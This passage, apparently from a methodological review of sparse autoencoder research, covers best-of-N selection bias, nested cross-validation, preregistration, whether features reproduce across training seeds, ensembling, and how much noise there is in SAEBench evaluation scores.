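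The formula assumes that the runs are independent draws from one distribution, as in a random search or a set of random seeds. Grids, which many SAE papers use, and adaptive searches, which choose each new configuration based on earlier scores, violate this assumption, so the curve describes only the finished set of runs. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), which compares two training algorithms, shuffles the 23 candidates in each case 10,000 times and averages the best result after each number of tries. The paper warns that the resulting curve does not predict how a new adaptive search would go, because earlier results had influenced which candidates were in the set.

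Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, criticised the formula on two grounds. They proved that it underestimates the expected best score whenever n is above one and the scores vary. The cause is drawing with replacement, which can pick the same run twice and miss the top one. In the example with five SAEs, the estimate for n = 5 is 0.866, although the best of those five runs scored 0.870. They also found that the usual way of putting confidence intervals around the estimate, by resampling the runs, fails for large n. With 50 runs, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only about 70% of the time by n = 20. Their alternative averages the maximum over every possible subset of n different runs:

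$$\hat{U}_n = \sum_{i=n}^{B} v_i \, \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{B}{n}}$$

For n = 2 this gives 0.860 in the example, and it is right on average for any distribution.

A year later, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, accepted the proof but kept their recommendation. In simulations with 30 runs, the unbiased estimate varied more from one set of runs to the next, and the original formula had the lower mean squared error. When they drew small samples from 100 real runs of each of two text classifiers, the unbiased estimate ranked the worse one higher more often. This is easy to understand when n equals B, because the only subset is then the full set and the unbiased estimate is the best score observed, which depends on luck.

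For SAE research, the choice between the two formulas matters little as long as n stays well below B. Showing the uncertainty is more important. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) provides confidence bands that hold for the whole curve at once, whatever the distribution of scores. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025) models the top end of the distribution, so that researchers can extrapolate to larger budgets than they had.

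These curves are all still optimistic because they are built from validation scores. In the worked example, the curve would reach 0.888 at ten runs, while the true quality of the selected SAE reaches only 0.863. A group can correct this by testing every run and replacing each v_i in the formula with the test score of the run ranked i-th on validation. The curve then shows the expected test score of the SAE that a group with n runs would choose. Testing every run does no harm as long as nobody uses the test scores to choose among them.

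### Nested cross-validation

When labelled data are scarce, a group may not be able to spare a separate test set. Nested cross-validation reuses the data without letting the selection see the examples that score it. The data are split into, say, five parts. For each part in turn:

1. Set the part aside.
2. Run the entire selection on the other four, using cross-validation within them to score each configuration.
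3. Train the winning configuration on those four parts.
4. Score the result on the part set aside.

The average of the five scores estimates how well the whole procedure works, including the selection. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) proves that when a candidate is chosen on some data and scored on the rest, its score on average never exceeds the true value of the best candidate. This is because the score is an unbiased estimate of the chosen candidate's value, which can't be higher than the best candidate's. The highest observed average, by contrast, tends to be too high. If a conservative estimate still beats a baseline, the comparison is easier to trust.

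*EasyClassifier* (2026), a tool for researchers who don't program, includes this procedure. Its evaluation held out half of each dataset to establish the true performance. On a dataset of 183 births, the common practice of preparing all the data together and reporting the best classifier's own score overstated accuracy by 9.9 percentage points, while the nested estimate overstated it by 2.5. Across the datasets, most of the error came from reporting the best classifier's own score and only a little from preparing the data together.

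Full nesting requires many SAE training runs: 255 for ten configurations with five outer and five inner parts. A version that takes less compute keeps the trained SAEs fixed and splits only the labelled evaluation data. It chooses an SAE on one half, scores it on the other, and averages the scores over many random splits. This removes the optimism, so it estimates the 0.863 in the worked example. It cannot estimate the 0.856, because that requires training with new seeds.

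Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, developed a method of this type for language-model prompts. They used questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, to compare the method with reporting the best prompt's score on the same questions used to choose that prompt. That score exceeded their reference value by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, depending on the subject and search method.

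Those figures overstate the optimism. They compare the winner's score with a weighted average over all the shortlisted prompts. The weights are nearly equal, with a prompt at 35% accuracy getting only about 5% more weight than one at 30%, so part of the gap reflects a real difference between the best prompt and the average one. The researchers note that the gap mixes estimation error with a difference between reporting rules. They also tested the plain version, which picks one winner on half of the questions and scores it on the other half. Its estimates were 0.7 to 0.9 points below the winner's own score in all four summaries. This difference is a better estimate of the optimism, though if anything slightly too high, because choosing on half of the questions finds a somewhat worse prompt.

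### Fixing the plan and publishing every fit

All these corrections require the true N, which researchers may not know. Picard points out that people adjust their models many times during development and each adjustment also draws new random numbers, so they may search for a lucky seed without meaning to. A paper can report all ten runs of its final search and leave out forty earlier ones. Preregistration addresses this by fixing the configurations, the number of seeds and the definition of success before the runs begin.

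Plascencia (2026) did this for SAEs in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*. The study used artificial data with 256 known features packed into 64 dimensions. In some pairs, one feature could occur only with the other, as "dog" occurs only with "animal". Plascencia tested when an SAE learns the true features and when it merges such pairs, a question that an existing research agenda had posed with a full protocol. An SAE counted as recovering the true features if each one had its own latent, with a decoder direction whose cosine similarity to the feature was at least 0.95.

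Plascencia trained SAEs with 20 seeds for each of ten combinations of pairing, sparsity penalty and width, and reported all 200 fits. None recovered the full set of features, and none merged a pair. The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but their latents mostly pointed in noticeably different directions from the true features and were active 10 to 28 times as often as those features.

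A result like this depends on having every run. Of the 200 SAEs, 44 matched at least one true feature, so a paper that showed only its best examples could have given the impression of partial success. Across all runs, there were 215 matches out of a possible 51,200. The full count also lets us estimate an upper limit on the chance of recovery. If that chance was the same for all 200 runs, it is below about 1.5% with 95% confidence. For any single combination, which had only 20 runs, the limit is about 14%, so rare successes remain possible.

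Plascencia chose which ten of the protocol's 165 combinations to run. A further 3,300 fits covered the whole grid with a faster training method that the protocol did not allow. They too produced no recoveries or merges, although a third of those SAEs had only 128 latents and could not have recovered 256 features.

The release includes the code, the preregistration and a master seed from which all the random numbers derive. The paper is inconsistent about which trained SAEs are included. In one passage, the release covers the initial and final weights for all 200 fits, but in the next it covers weights for only six of the ten combinations. A group that wants others to check every run should make clear which weights it is releasing, because others need them to do new analyses without retraining the SAEs.

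Preregistration also helped Hu and Tang catch their own mistake. In their early runs, some systems got steadily worse while reporting gains, which matched an earlier study's finding. That decline did not appear in the preregistered runs.

### What a current paper should report

Dodge and colleagues proposed a reporting checklist in 2019 that covers the search range of each hyperparameter, the number of trials, the method of choosing among them, the best configuration, and the expected validation score or another summary of the distribution. They checked 50 language-processing papers from 2018 against it. Of these, 74% gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% gave the search ranges.

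*Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026) is an example of current good practice. Every training algorithm in the comparison gets the same number of trials on a given dataset, either 50 or 100, each run for a fifth of the full training length. The researchers use these trials only to choose a configuration, which they then retrain at full length with three seeds. They report the results of the full-length runs with their standard deviation, along with the size of the search. They never report the best point along a training curve.

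In the worked example, retraining with new seeds removes the effect of the winner's lucky seed, and evaluating the new runs on fresh examples also removes the luck in its validation score. The average of the new runs then estimates the 0.856 that a reader can expect from the recipe. Retraining takes only a few runs beyond the search, although three seeds give only a rough estimate of the spread.

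An SAE paper could do the same with a short table that lists each run's configuration, seed, validation score and test score, and marks the run the researchers kept. Once the runs are finished, this takes almost no work beyond the extra test evaluations.

### The reply that users need one good SAE

Defenders of best-of-N selection can argue that people use SAEs one at a time. A team that will install one SAE to detect unsafe text does need the chosen SAE's score on fresh test data, which is 0.863 in the example, and the average of 0.850 understates how well that SAE performs. But the validation score of 0.888 is too high for that team's purpose too, and anyone can still use the best SAE when the other runs are reported.

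The reply is stronger against papers that compare methods only by their means. Suppose method A produces SAEs with a true mean quality of 0.850 and a standard deviation of 0.005, while method B has a mean of 0.845 and a standard deviation of 0.015. Someone who trains one SAE should choose A, but someone who can train ten and pick the best without error should expect 0.858 from A and 0.868 from B. Comparing only the means would lead this second person to choose the wrong method.

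The expected-best curve settles that disagreement better than the mean or the maximum alone, because it includes both. At n = 1 it gives the average score that a reader with one run should expect, and at larger n it gives the best-of-N result that Bethard would compare. A group can draw the curve only if it has kept the scores of all its runs.

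## The case for relying on features that recur across runs

Publishing every run's score shows how well a training recipe works, but not whether any two runs found the same features. Researchers who make claims about what a language model represents therefore need to reproduce the features, not just the score.

Scores settle with much less training data than features do. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of SAE on activations from three language models, using 5, 25 or 50 million tokens, and compared them with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. On Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, even the 5-million-token SAEs came close to the reference in loss recovered and in sparse probing with one latent, but their latents matched it much less closely. With BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active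 latents across a batch, only 2% of features strictly matched the reference at 5 million tokens, and 29% at 50 million.

These percentages compare SAEs trained on different amounts of data, so they don't show how often two 50-million-token SAEs would agree. More data doesn't guarantee agreement either. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the features converge as the data grow, assuming, among other things, that a single set of features minimises the loss and that training finds it. The results of Tang and colleagues cast doubt on both assumptions, because many weight settings can reach zero error and training can get stuck before it reaches any of them.

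### Matching the latents of two SAEs

Latents have no natural order, so latent 7 in one SAE need not correspond to latent 7 in another. Researchers have to match latents across SAEs before they can count shared features. They usually compare the latents' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that coincide, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions.

Suppose SAEs A and B have three latents each, with decoder directions in a plane. A's directions lie at 0°, 30° and 150°, and B's at 20°, 50° and 210°. The cosines are:

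| | B1 (20°) | B2 (50°) | B3 (210°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (0°) | 0.94 | 0.64 | −0.87 |
| A2 (30°) | 0.98 | 0.94 | −1.00 |
| A3 (150°) | −0.64 | −0.17 | 0.50 |

The simplest rule pairs each latent in A with its nearest neighbour in B, which matches both A1 and A2 to B1. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Here it pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total of 2.38. Pairing A2 with its nearest neighbour, B1, would leave A1 with B2 and lower the total to 2.13.

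In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose run this algorithm twice, once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder directions. They count a feature as shared if both pairings give its latent the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. Suppose the encoder directions in the example give the same pairs as the decoder directions, with cosines of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.40. Then only A1 and B1 count as a shared feature. A2 and B2 write nearly the same direction into the reconstruction, but their encoder cosine is below 0.7, so they may respond to different inputs.

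A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance. Two random directions in 512 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.035 (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026, *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*). But a cosine of 0.7 is also an angle of about 46°, which leaves room for real differences between matched latents. The number of matches also depends on the exact threshold. Paulo and Belrose found that latents with the same partner in both pairings had an average cosine of 0.72, just above the threshold, compared with 0.33 for the others.

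### How much two seeds share

Paulo and Belrose trained their main SAEs on one feed-forward layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Each SAE had 32,768 latents, used the TopK rule and was trained on 8 billion tokens. The seed changed only the initial weights, and every SAE received the same data in the same order. Two of these SAEs shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs with 131,072 latents, trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%. The 2025 preprint and the 2026 ICLR version report the same figures.

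Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, for nine in total, and found that on average about 35% of the latents in each had no partner in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same independent 42% chance of reappearing in each new run, only about 1.3% (0.58⁸) would have no partner in eight runs. Some latents must therefore recur reliably while others almost never do. As the number of seeds grew, the share with no partner fell slowly, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline significantly better than one that falls to zero.

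The overlap depended on how they trained the SAEs:

- Width. Wider SAEs shared a smaller fraction of their features.
- Sparsity. Raising k reduced the overlap.
- Training length. Longer training increased it.
- Architecture. On GPT-2, ReLU SAEs and a related gated design overlapped more than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies had found that more than 90% of latents recurred in narrower ReLU SAEs.
- Layer. On Pythia, the overlap was nearly constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one.

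The latents that fired least often were the most likely to have no match in another run, although some unmatched latents fired more often than those found in every run.

Unmatched latents can be meaningful. When Paulo and Belrose scored latents with automated interpretation, descriptions of latents found in more runs scored higher on average, but many latents found in only one run also had good descriptions. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. The latent assigned to it in the second SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and fired on fragments of words. Paulo and Belrose chose this pair for its contrast, so it isn't typical, but it shows that a run can miss an interpretable feature. They conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, not a complete list of the features the model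 uses.

### What happens to the features that don't recur

When a second SAE lacks a feature, it may have lost the information or divided it up differently. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, used many more seeds to tell these cases apart. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 could be active at once. For each latent in one SAE, they measured its reappearance rate, the share of the other 95 SAEs that had a latent whose decoder cosine with it was at least 0.7. They called a latent stable if the rate was at least 95% and unstable if it was at most 5%.

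Gerasimov and colleagues found an average reappearance rate of about 75%, with about 52% of latents stable and 10% unstable. These results look much better than those of Paulo and Belrose, but the two studies used different models, layers and widths, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions, ignoring the encoder. These differences could explain more of the gap than letting several latents share a partner, since one-to-one matching gave almost the same set of matches. Longer training reduced the unstable share only to about 8%, where it levelled off after 10 billion tokens.

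To compare how much stable and unstable latents contribute, Gerasimov and colleagues removed randomly chosen latents from each group. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one because unstable latents fire less often, on about 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Four average unstable latents therefore fire more often in total than one stable latent. Removing the stable latents still reduced explained variance much more than removing the unstable ones, which reduced it only slightly. The effect on the language model's next-token predictions followed the same pattern.

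This is good evidence that a winning SAE's reconstruction score comes mostly from features that would also appear in other runs. The score therefore gives little information about the unstable latents, so a group could choose between two SAEs without noticing that those latents were completely different.

Stable and unstable latents also tend to respond to different kinds of text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable latents but only 11% of those of stable ones. "Phrase" appeared in 4% of the descriptions for unstable latents and 32% for stable ones. A typical unstable latent fired on words beginning with "Tro", and a typical stable one fired on "no longer" and similar expressions.

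### Different latents in the same subspace

Two SAEs can divide the same part of activation space in different ways. Suppose several features lie in one plane. One SAE has latents pointing at 0°, 120° and 240° in that plane, and another has them at 60°, 180° and 300°. Both SAEs cover the plane, since each can build any vector in it from at most two latents with positive values. But the nearest latents in the two SAEs are 60° apart, with a cosine of 0.5, so none of them match.

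Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. They measured the effective rank of the decoder directions for stable and unstable latents, which is roughly the number of independent dimensions each group fills. It was 59% to 65% of the available dimensions for unstable latents and about 80% for stable ones. The main directions of one SAE's unstable latents also described another SAE's unstable latents well.

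That last result would be more convincing if the subspace were smaller, because a subspace that fills about 60% of the dimensions will capture much of almost any set of directions. For more specific evidence, Gerasimov and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish one SAE's unstable latents from its other latents by their decoder directions, and it worked almost as well on an SAE from another seed. So unstable latents do seem to occupy a similar region in each run.

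Gerasimov and colleagues also tested the explanation on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost every time, but the features in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 25%. Crowding features into a small subspace is therefore enough to make them unstable. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove every unstable feature in a real model has the same cause.

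If the explanation is right, researchers can still make claims about unstable latents, but the claims should be broader. For example, if one SAE has a latent for words beginning with "Tro", researchers might say that a region of activation space carries information about how words begin, but the latent alone isn't enough to show that the model has a feature for "Tro" words.

### When removing a match has the same effect

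Researchers often ablate a feature, meaning they remove its contribution and run the rest of the model to see what changes. A pair of latents can meet the 0.7 threshold and still have different effects when ablated. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* tests this on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn images into vectors. The study used three set-ups with five SAEs each. It sampled 128 latents from every SAE and paired each latent with its match in each of the other four, for 2,560 pairs per set-up.

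For each pair, the researcher ablated one latent, then separately ablated its match, and compared the resulting changes in the network's output. The error is the squared distance between the two changes divided by the squared size of the first. A pair passed if its error was at most 0.25. Between 12% and 70% of the pairs passed, depending on the set-up. None passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions or when the researcher shuffled the matches among trained latents.

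The same error, measured at the layer where the ablation takes place, has a simple formula:

$$\text{error} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here c is the cosine between the two decoder directions, ρ is the cosine between the latents' values across tokens, and r is the overall size of the second latent's values relative to the first's. If two latents fire on the same tokens with the same strength, r and ρ are both 1, and a decoder cosine of 0.7 gives an error of 0.6, more than twice the limit. Even the most favourable r would only lower the error to 0.51. A pair can pass at that layer only if its decoder cosine is at least 0.87.

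The measurements at the network's output support the same conclusion. A rule that required a decoder cosine of at least 0.96 and an encoder cosine of at least 0.71 was wrong about at most 3.4% of pairs in any set-up. The usual threshold of 0.7 may be adequate for saying that two runs found related features, but it is too low for saying that removing either feature would have the same effect.

This evidence comes from image models and from SAEs trained on only 4,000 images, so the pass rates may be quite different for language models. The study also left out latents that were active on fewer than eight images in either of two sets of 500. The main drawback of the approach is that it requires several SAEs and a run of the network's later layers for every ablation. The layer formula avoids those runs and was wrong about at most 1.3% of pairs on the first set of test images, but the researcher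 added it after seeing the main results.

### Combining several runs

*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* compares two ways of combining SAEs, bagging and boosting.

In bagging, the group trains SAEs from different initial weights and averages their reconstructions. This is the same as combining all their latents in one large SAE and dividing each latent's value by the number of SAEs. Averaging helps because some of the SAEs' errors cancel out. In boosting, the group trains the SAEs one after another. Each SAE after the first learns to reconstruct what the earlier ones missed, and the reconstruction is the sum of all their outputs.

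These are the results for ensembles of eight SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, with a single SAE of the same total width for comparison:

| Method | Explained variance | Stability | Training time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE | 0.920 | 0.581 | 11 hours |
| One SAE, eight times as wide | 0.948 | 0.268 | 60 hours |
| Bagging | 0.974 | 0.633 | 89 hours |
| Boosting | 0.995 | 0.583 | 125 hours |

To measure stability, the researchers repeated each method five times, found the highest cosine between each latent and any latent in the other four repetitions, and averaged these maximums. Bagging automatically scores higher on this measure because each latent is compared with latents from 32 other SAEs instead of four, which makes a close match more likely. Its latents come from ordinary training, so bagging doesn't make any of them more reproducible. Boosting also has more latents to compare, yet its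 stability is almost the same as a single SAE's.

Bagging improved some practical results. On Gemma, the best single latent for detecting positive reviews had an accuracy of 0.883, up from 0.797 with one SAE. But keeping near-copies of the same latent can make a concept harder to remove. One test on Pythia 70M removed 20 gender-related latents to stop a classifier from using gender to tell professors from nurses. On a scale from 0 (no improvement) to 1 (matching a classifier trained on balanced data), the score fell from 0.039 with one SAE to 0.021 with bagging, probably because other copies of the gender information remained. With boosting, it was 0.066.

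Bagging eight SAEs takes eight times as much computing as training one, although a group with eight GPUs can train them all at once. On Gemma, boosting took about 11 times as long as training one SAE, and its SAEs have to be trained one after another.

Gerasimov and colleagues built an SAE of ordinary width by pooling latents from several SAEs, dropping any whose cosine similarity with a latent already in the pool was at least 0.7. They estimated how often each remaining latent reappeared, kept the 16,384 with the highest rates, and trained the resulting SAE briefly on about 2 million tokens. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. It scored higher than the ordinary SAE on sparse probing with one latent (0.673 against 0.656) and on automatic descriptions (0.850 against 0.818), but slightly lower on two tests of removing specific information (0.258 against 0.269 and 0.090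 against 0.107).

Most of the compute needed for pooling goes into training the original SAEs. A modest number of them was enough for stable latents to dominate the pooled SAE. A group that has already trained one configuration with several seeds, intending to keep the best, could therefore pool them with little compute beyond the final tuning. That tuning made some of the selected latents less reproducible, which Gerasimov and colleagues take as a sign that less stable directions can be useful for reconstruction.

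### Making one run more reproducible

Choosing another architecture is a simpler way to get more stable features. In the GPT-2 comparison by Gerasimov and colleagues, 0.3% of latents were unstable in a ReLU SAE with about 62 active latents, compared with 9.8% in a TopK SAE with 64. But the ReLU SAE explained less of the variance, 83.3% compared with 89.2% for the TopK SAE. JumpReLU, which learns a separate firing threshold for each latent, was between the two, with 3.4% unstable latents and 88.4% of the variance explained.

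Choosing by reconstruction can therefore reduce reproducibility. It would favour TopK in this comparison. It also tends to favour wider SAEs and larger values of k, both of which reduced the overlap between seeds in Paulo and Belrose's experiments.

Another approach is to penalize large weights. Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on the squared encoder and decoder weights of TopK SAEs on Pythia 70M. Across three seeds, the share of live latents that met Paulo and Belrose's strict standard rose from under 2% to about 35%. The penalty requires extra runs only to choose its strength.

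The drawback is that most latents died. With k = 40, only 1,699 of 16,384 survived in the SAE that Jedryszek and Crook examined. If 35% of those were shared, that is about 600 features, compared with fewer than 330 without the penalty. The number of reproducible features therefore grew much less than the percentage did. They suspect that most of the benefit comes from making the SAE smaller, but they did not compare the penalized SAE with one trained from the start with about 1,700 latents, which would test this.

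They also tried steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the model's activations as it writes. A language model judged whether the text became more closely related to the latent's described concept. The success rate rose from 6.3% to 13.0%, but only 185 of the 300 latents sampled from the penalised SAE had a valid description to test. Counting the other 115 as failures would lower the 13.0% to 8.0%.

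Aligned training also changes the SAE's weights, but without killing latents. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) require the inner product of each latent's encoder and decoder directions to equal 1. With no bias, a latent that meets this condition reconstructs its own decoder direction exactly. Suppose a latent has the decoder direction (0.6, 0.8) and training produces the encoder direction (1, 0), so their inner product is 0.6. The method adds 0.4 times the decoder direction to the encoder, giving (1.24, 0.32), which raises the inner product to 1.

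Brzozowski and Chung trained SAEs on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B with 50 million tokens. Aligned training reduced the share of dead latents from roughly 20% to nearly zero in ReLU SAEs with about 4,000 latents. It also made decoder directions more similar across seeds throughout training in TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents on Gemma. The method adds no settings to tune, and they report that it needs no extra compute. But they measure stability by the average cosine similarity between each latent and its nearest match in the other SAE, which doesn't measure how many features would count as shared. Still, their result suggests that SAEs can become more consistent without losing most of their latents.

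All of these comparisons depend on the runs being independent. Brzozowski and Chung report that archetypal SAEs, an earlier design, appeared stable because every run had the same starting point. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Its developers told them that every SAE was trained with the same seed, so another team's success in matching features between adjacent layers may partly depend on the shared seed.

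Song and colleagues have proposed making consistency across runs a standard measure for SAEs, which would require researchers to agree on how to measure it. Current studies differ on whether to compare encoders as well as decoders, whether to count matches or average the cosines, and whether to leave out dead latents. The set-up also affects the result. Under nearly the same strict rule, two ordinary SAEs shared 42% of their features in Paulo and Belrose's main experiment, but less than 2% in Jedryszek and Crook's work. A consistency score therefore means little without the matching rule, the width and the amount of training data.

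### Shared mistakes

A feature can recur in every run and still be wrong, because runs that share the same data, architecture and loss can all produce the same error. Suppose two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), nearly always occur together with value 1. An SAE with a latent for each pays a sparsity penalty proportional to 1 + 1 = 2. A single latent pointing halfway between them can reconstruct both with a value of √2, which reduces the 2 to about 1.41. The penalty pushes every run towards the merged latent, so repeating the training with new seeds doesn't correct the error.

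This may not happen often, since none of Plascencia's 200 SAEs merged a pair of features. But runs could also share other errors. Paulo and Belrose describe earlier work in which a latent for words starting with L failed to fire on "lion" because a more specific latent fired instead. Leaving the general latent inactive makes the SAE sparser, so different seeds could easily learn the same gap. A researcher who found that latent in every run would be wrong to think that it detected every word starting with L, even though it was reproducible.

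Recurrence helps rule out some false findings, since few features were stable when Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. To find errors that all runs share, researchers need other evidence, such as labelled examples or interventions. Matching features across architectures would also help, because those runs share fewer design choices.

### Rare features and discarded runs

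A rare feature may matter a great deal and still fail to recur. Unstable latents fire less often than stable ones, and most of the unstable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues describe seem unimportant. But their removal tests measure average effects, which can hide a large effect on a few tokens. If a latent fires on one token in 100,000, and removing it raises the model's loss on that token by 5, the average loss rises by only 0.00005. That average would understate the latent's importance if the latent responded to a rare phrase that triggers dangerous behaviour.

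Requiring features to recur could remove the ones a safety team is looking for, and so could keeping only the best run. Suppose an SAE has a 10% chance of learning some safety-relevant feature, independently of its score. The best of ten runs then has a 10% chance of containing the feature, while the chance that at least one of the ten contains it is 65%. If the team keeps only features found in at least five runs, the chance of retaining this one is about 0.2%.

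Paulo and Belrose found interpretable latents that appeared in only one run, which makes this concern realistic, although neither they nor Gerasimov and colleagues tested specifically for safety-relevant features. A team searching for signs of danger has good reason to examine the latents from every run and to use the reappearance rate as information about each latent rather than as a condition for keeping it. A high reappearance rate matters much more if the team wants to claim that the model relies on a particular feature.

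Examining every run also creates more chances for a false discovery. Ten SAEs with 16,384 latents each give 163,840 candidates, and the latent that best matches a set of labelled examples may match them partly by luck. The team would need to check that latent on new examples, just as it would check a winning SAE on an untouched test set.

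## Whether validation scores identify the better autoencoder

To be useful for choosing an SAE, a validation score should be nearly the same when the same SAE is measured again, and it should be higher for better SAEs. If a group recommends its winning settings to others, the advantage must also remain after retraining with a new seed. Recent studies have tested the standard SAE scores on these three points, and few scores do well on all of them.

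### The scores in SAEBench

Most of this evidence concerns *SAEBench*, the suite in which Karvonen and colleagues brought eight scores together. They built it because researchers had mostly judged new SAE designs by reconstruction at a given sparsity, and they doubted that gains there carried over to practical uses. Four of the eight are loss recovered, sparse probing, automated interpretation and RAVEL, the test that tries to move Paris to Japan. RAVEL's main result, disentanglement, is the average of how often the edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone. The other four scores are:

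- Feature absorption, which measures how often a specific latent fires in place of a general one, as in the "lion" example.
- Unlearning, which pushes selected latents to negative values and checks whether the model loses its knowledge of biology but keeps the rest.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR), which starts with a classifier trained on biased data, for example data in which every doctor is male. The evaluator sets the N latents most associated with gender to zero and measures how much of the lost accuracy returns. If the biased classifier scores 60% on balanced data, an unbiased one scores 90%, and the edit brings the biased one to 75%, the SCR score is 0.5.
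- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which trains one classifier per class, such as each of four professions. The evaluator zeroes the N latents that matter most to one classifier and subtracts the average damage to the others from the damage to that one.

The developers later added sae-probes, a version of sparse probing that uses 113 labelled datasets instead of five and tunes its classifiers more carefully.

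Which autoencoder ranks best can depend on the score used. In the comparison by Beattie and colleagues, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight scores in the usual range of sparsity, but slightly worse than other designs on reconstruction.

### Scoring the same SAE twice

Karvonen and colleagues required every score in the suite to be deterministic and reproducible. Fixing an evaluation's random seed achieves this, but it hides how much the score would change with another seed. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, published in May 2026, Chanin measured that change for six of the evaluations. He ran each one with five different seeds on a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents. He used the same SAE throughout, so all of the variation in each score is evaluation noise.

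| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Deviation as share of mean | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
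| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |

The last column gives the gap between two SAEs that evaluation noise alone would rarely produce. Suppose two SAEs are equally good and a group scores each of them once. If the noise in each score has standard deviation σ, the difference between the scores has variance 2σ², so its standard deviation is σ√2. With σ known exactly, 95% of such differences would fall within 1.96 × √2 × σ, or 2.77σ. Chanin had only an estimate, s, from five scores. He therefore replaced 1.96 with the corresponding value of the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which is 2.776:

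$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

A gap of 0.005 between two SAEs on sae-probes with five latents is too small to show that either is better. On TPP with ten latents, the mean score was 0.025 and the standard deviation was 0.010, so a gap would have to be about 0.039, which is more than the mean score, to show that one SAE is better.

Averaging several evaluations of each SAE lowers the limit. With S evaluations, the formula becomes

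$$|\Delta|^*_S = t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\; s\sqrt{2/S}$$

This gives about 2.3s for three evaluations and 1.5s for five. The limits in Chanin's appendix, 1.6s and 1.0s, omit the √2 in his formula, so some chance differences would pass as reliable.

The limit of 3.93s also applies only to two SAEs picked before anyone saw the scores. Among ten equally good SAEs, the gap between the highest and lowest score will often be larger. Under Tukey's range test, the standard correction, the limit for that gap is about 7.8s. This raises the minimum for sparse probing with one latent from 0.035 to about 0.07. As with optimism, scoring every candidate on the same examples reduces the problem.

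These limits are only approximate for other SAEs. When Chanin repeated the measurements on three more, the standard deviation of a score varied by up to about a factor of two. In one of the worse cases, SCR with 500 latents on an SAE for GPT-2, the standard deviation was 27% of the mean.

Expressing noise as a percentage of the score also makes accuracy scores look more precise than they are. On a smaller Gemma Scope SAE, sparse probing with five latents scored 0.858, but an SAE with random weights and the same sparsity scored 0.744. The useful range is therefore only about 0.11, and noise of 0.004 is 3.5% of that range, compared with 0.5% of the score.

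RAVEL's low noise is misleading in a different way. Its two components had standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018, but the standard deviation of their average was only 0.001, so one component must rise almost exactly as much as the other falls. A group that cares mainly about whether an edit works would have to use the cause component alone, for which the minimum reliable difference is 0.075.

### Training the same recipe again

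A score difference larger than the evaluation noise shows that two particular SAEs differ, but not that their settings caused the difference. To test for an effect of the settings, Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma 2 2B, with three seeds each. The variants differed only in the number of nested groups of latents drawn at each training step, from one to four. He evaluated each of the 12 runs at nine points during training, after a warm-up period, and recorded 34 scores each time.

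He then split the variance of each score into three parts. The variant part is the variance between the four variants' averages. The seed part is the variance between runs of the same variant, and the snapshot part is the variance along a single run. These are the shares for some of the scores:

| Score | Variant | Seed | Snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 27% | 8% | 65% |
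| RAVEL disentanglement | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| Automated interpretation | 16% | 11% | 72% |
| TPP, 10 latents | 10% | 13% | 77% |
| SCR, 10 latents | 9% | 45% | 46% |
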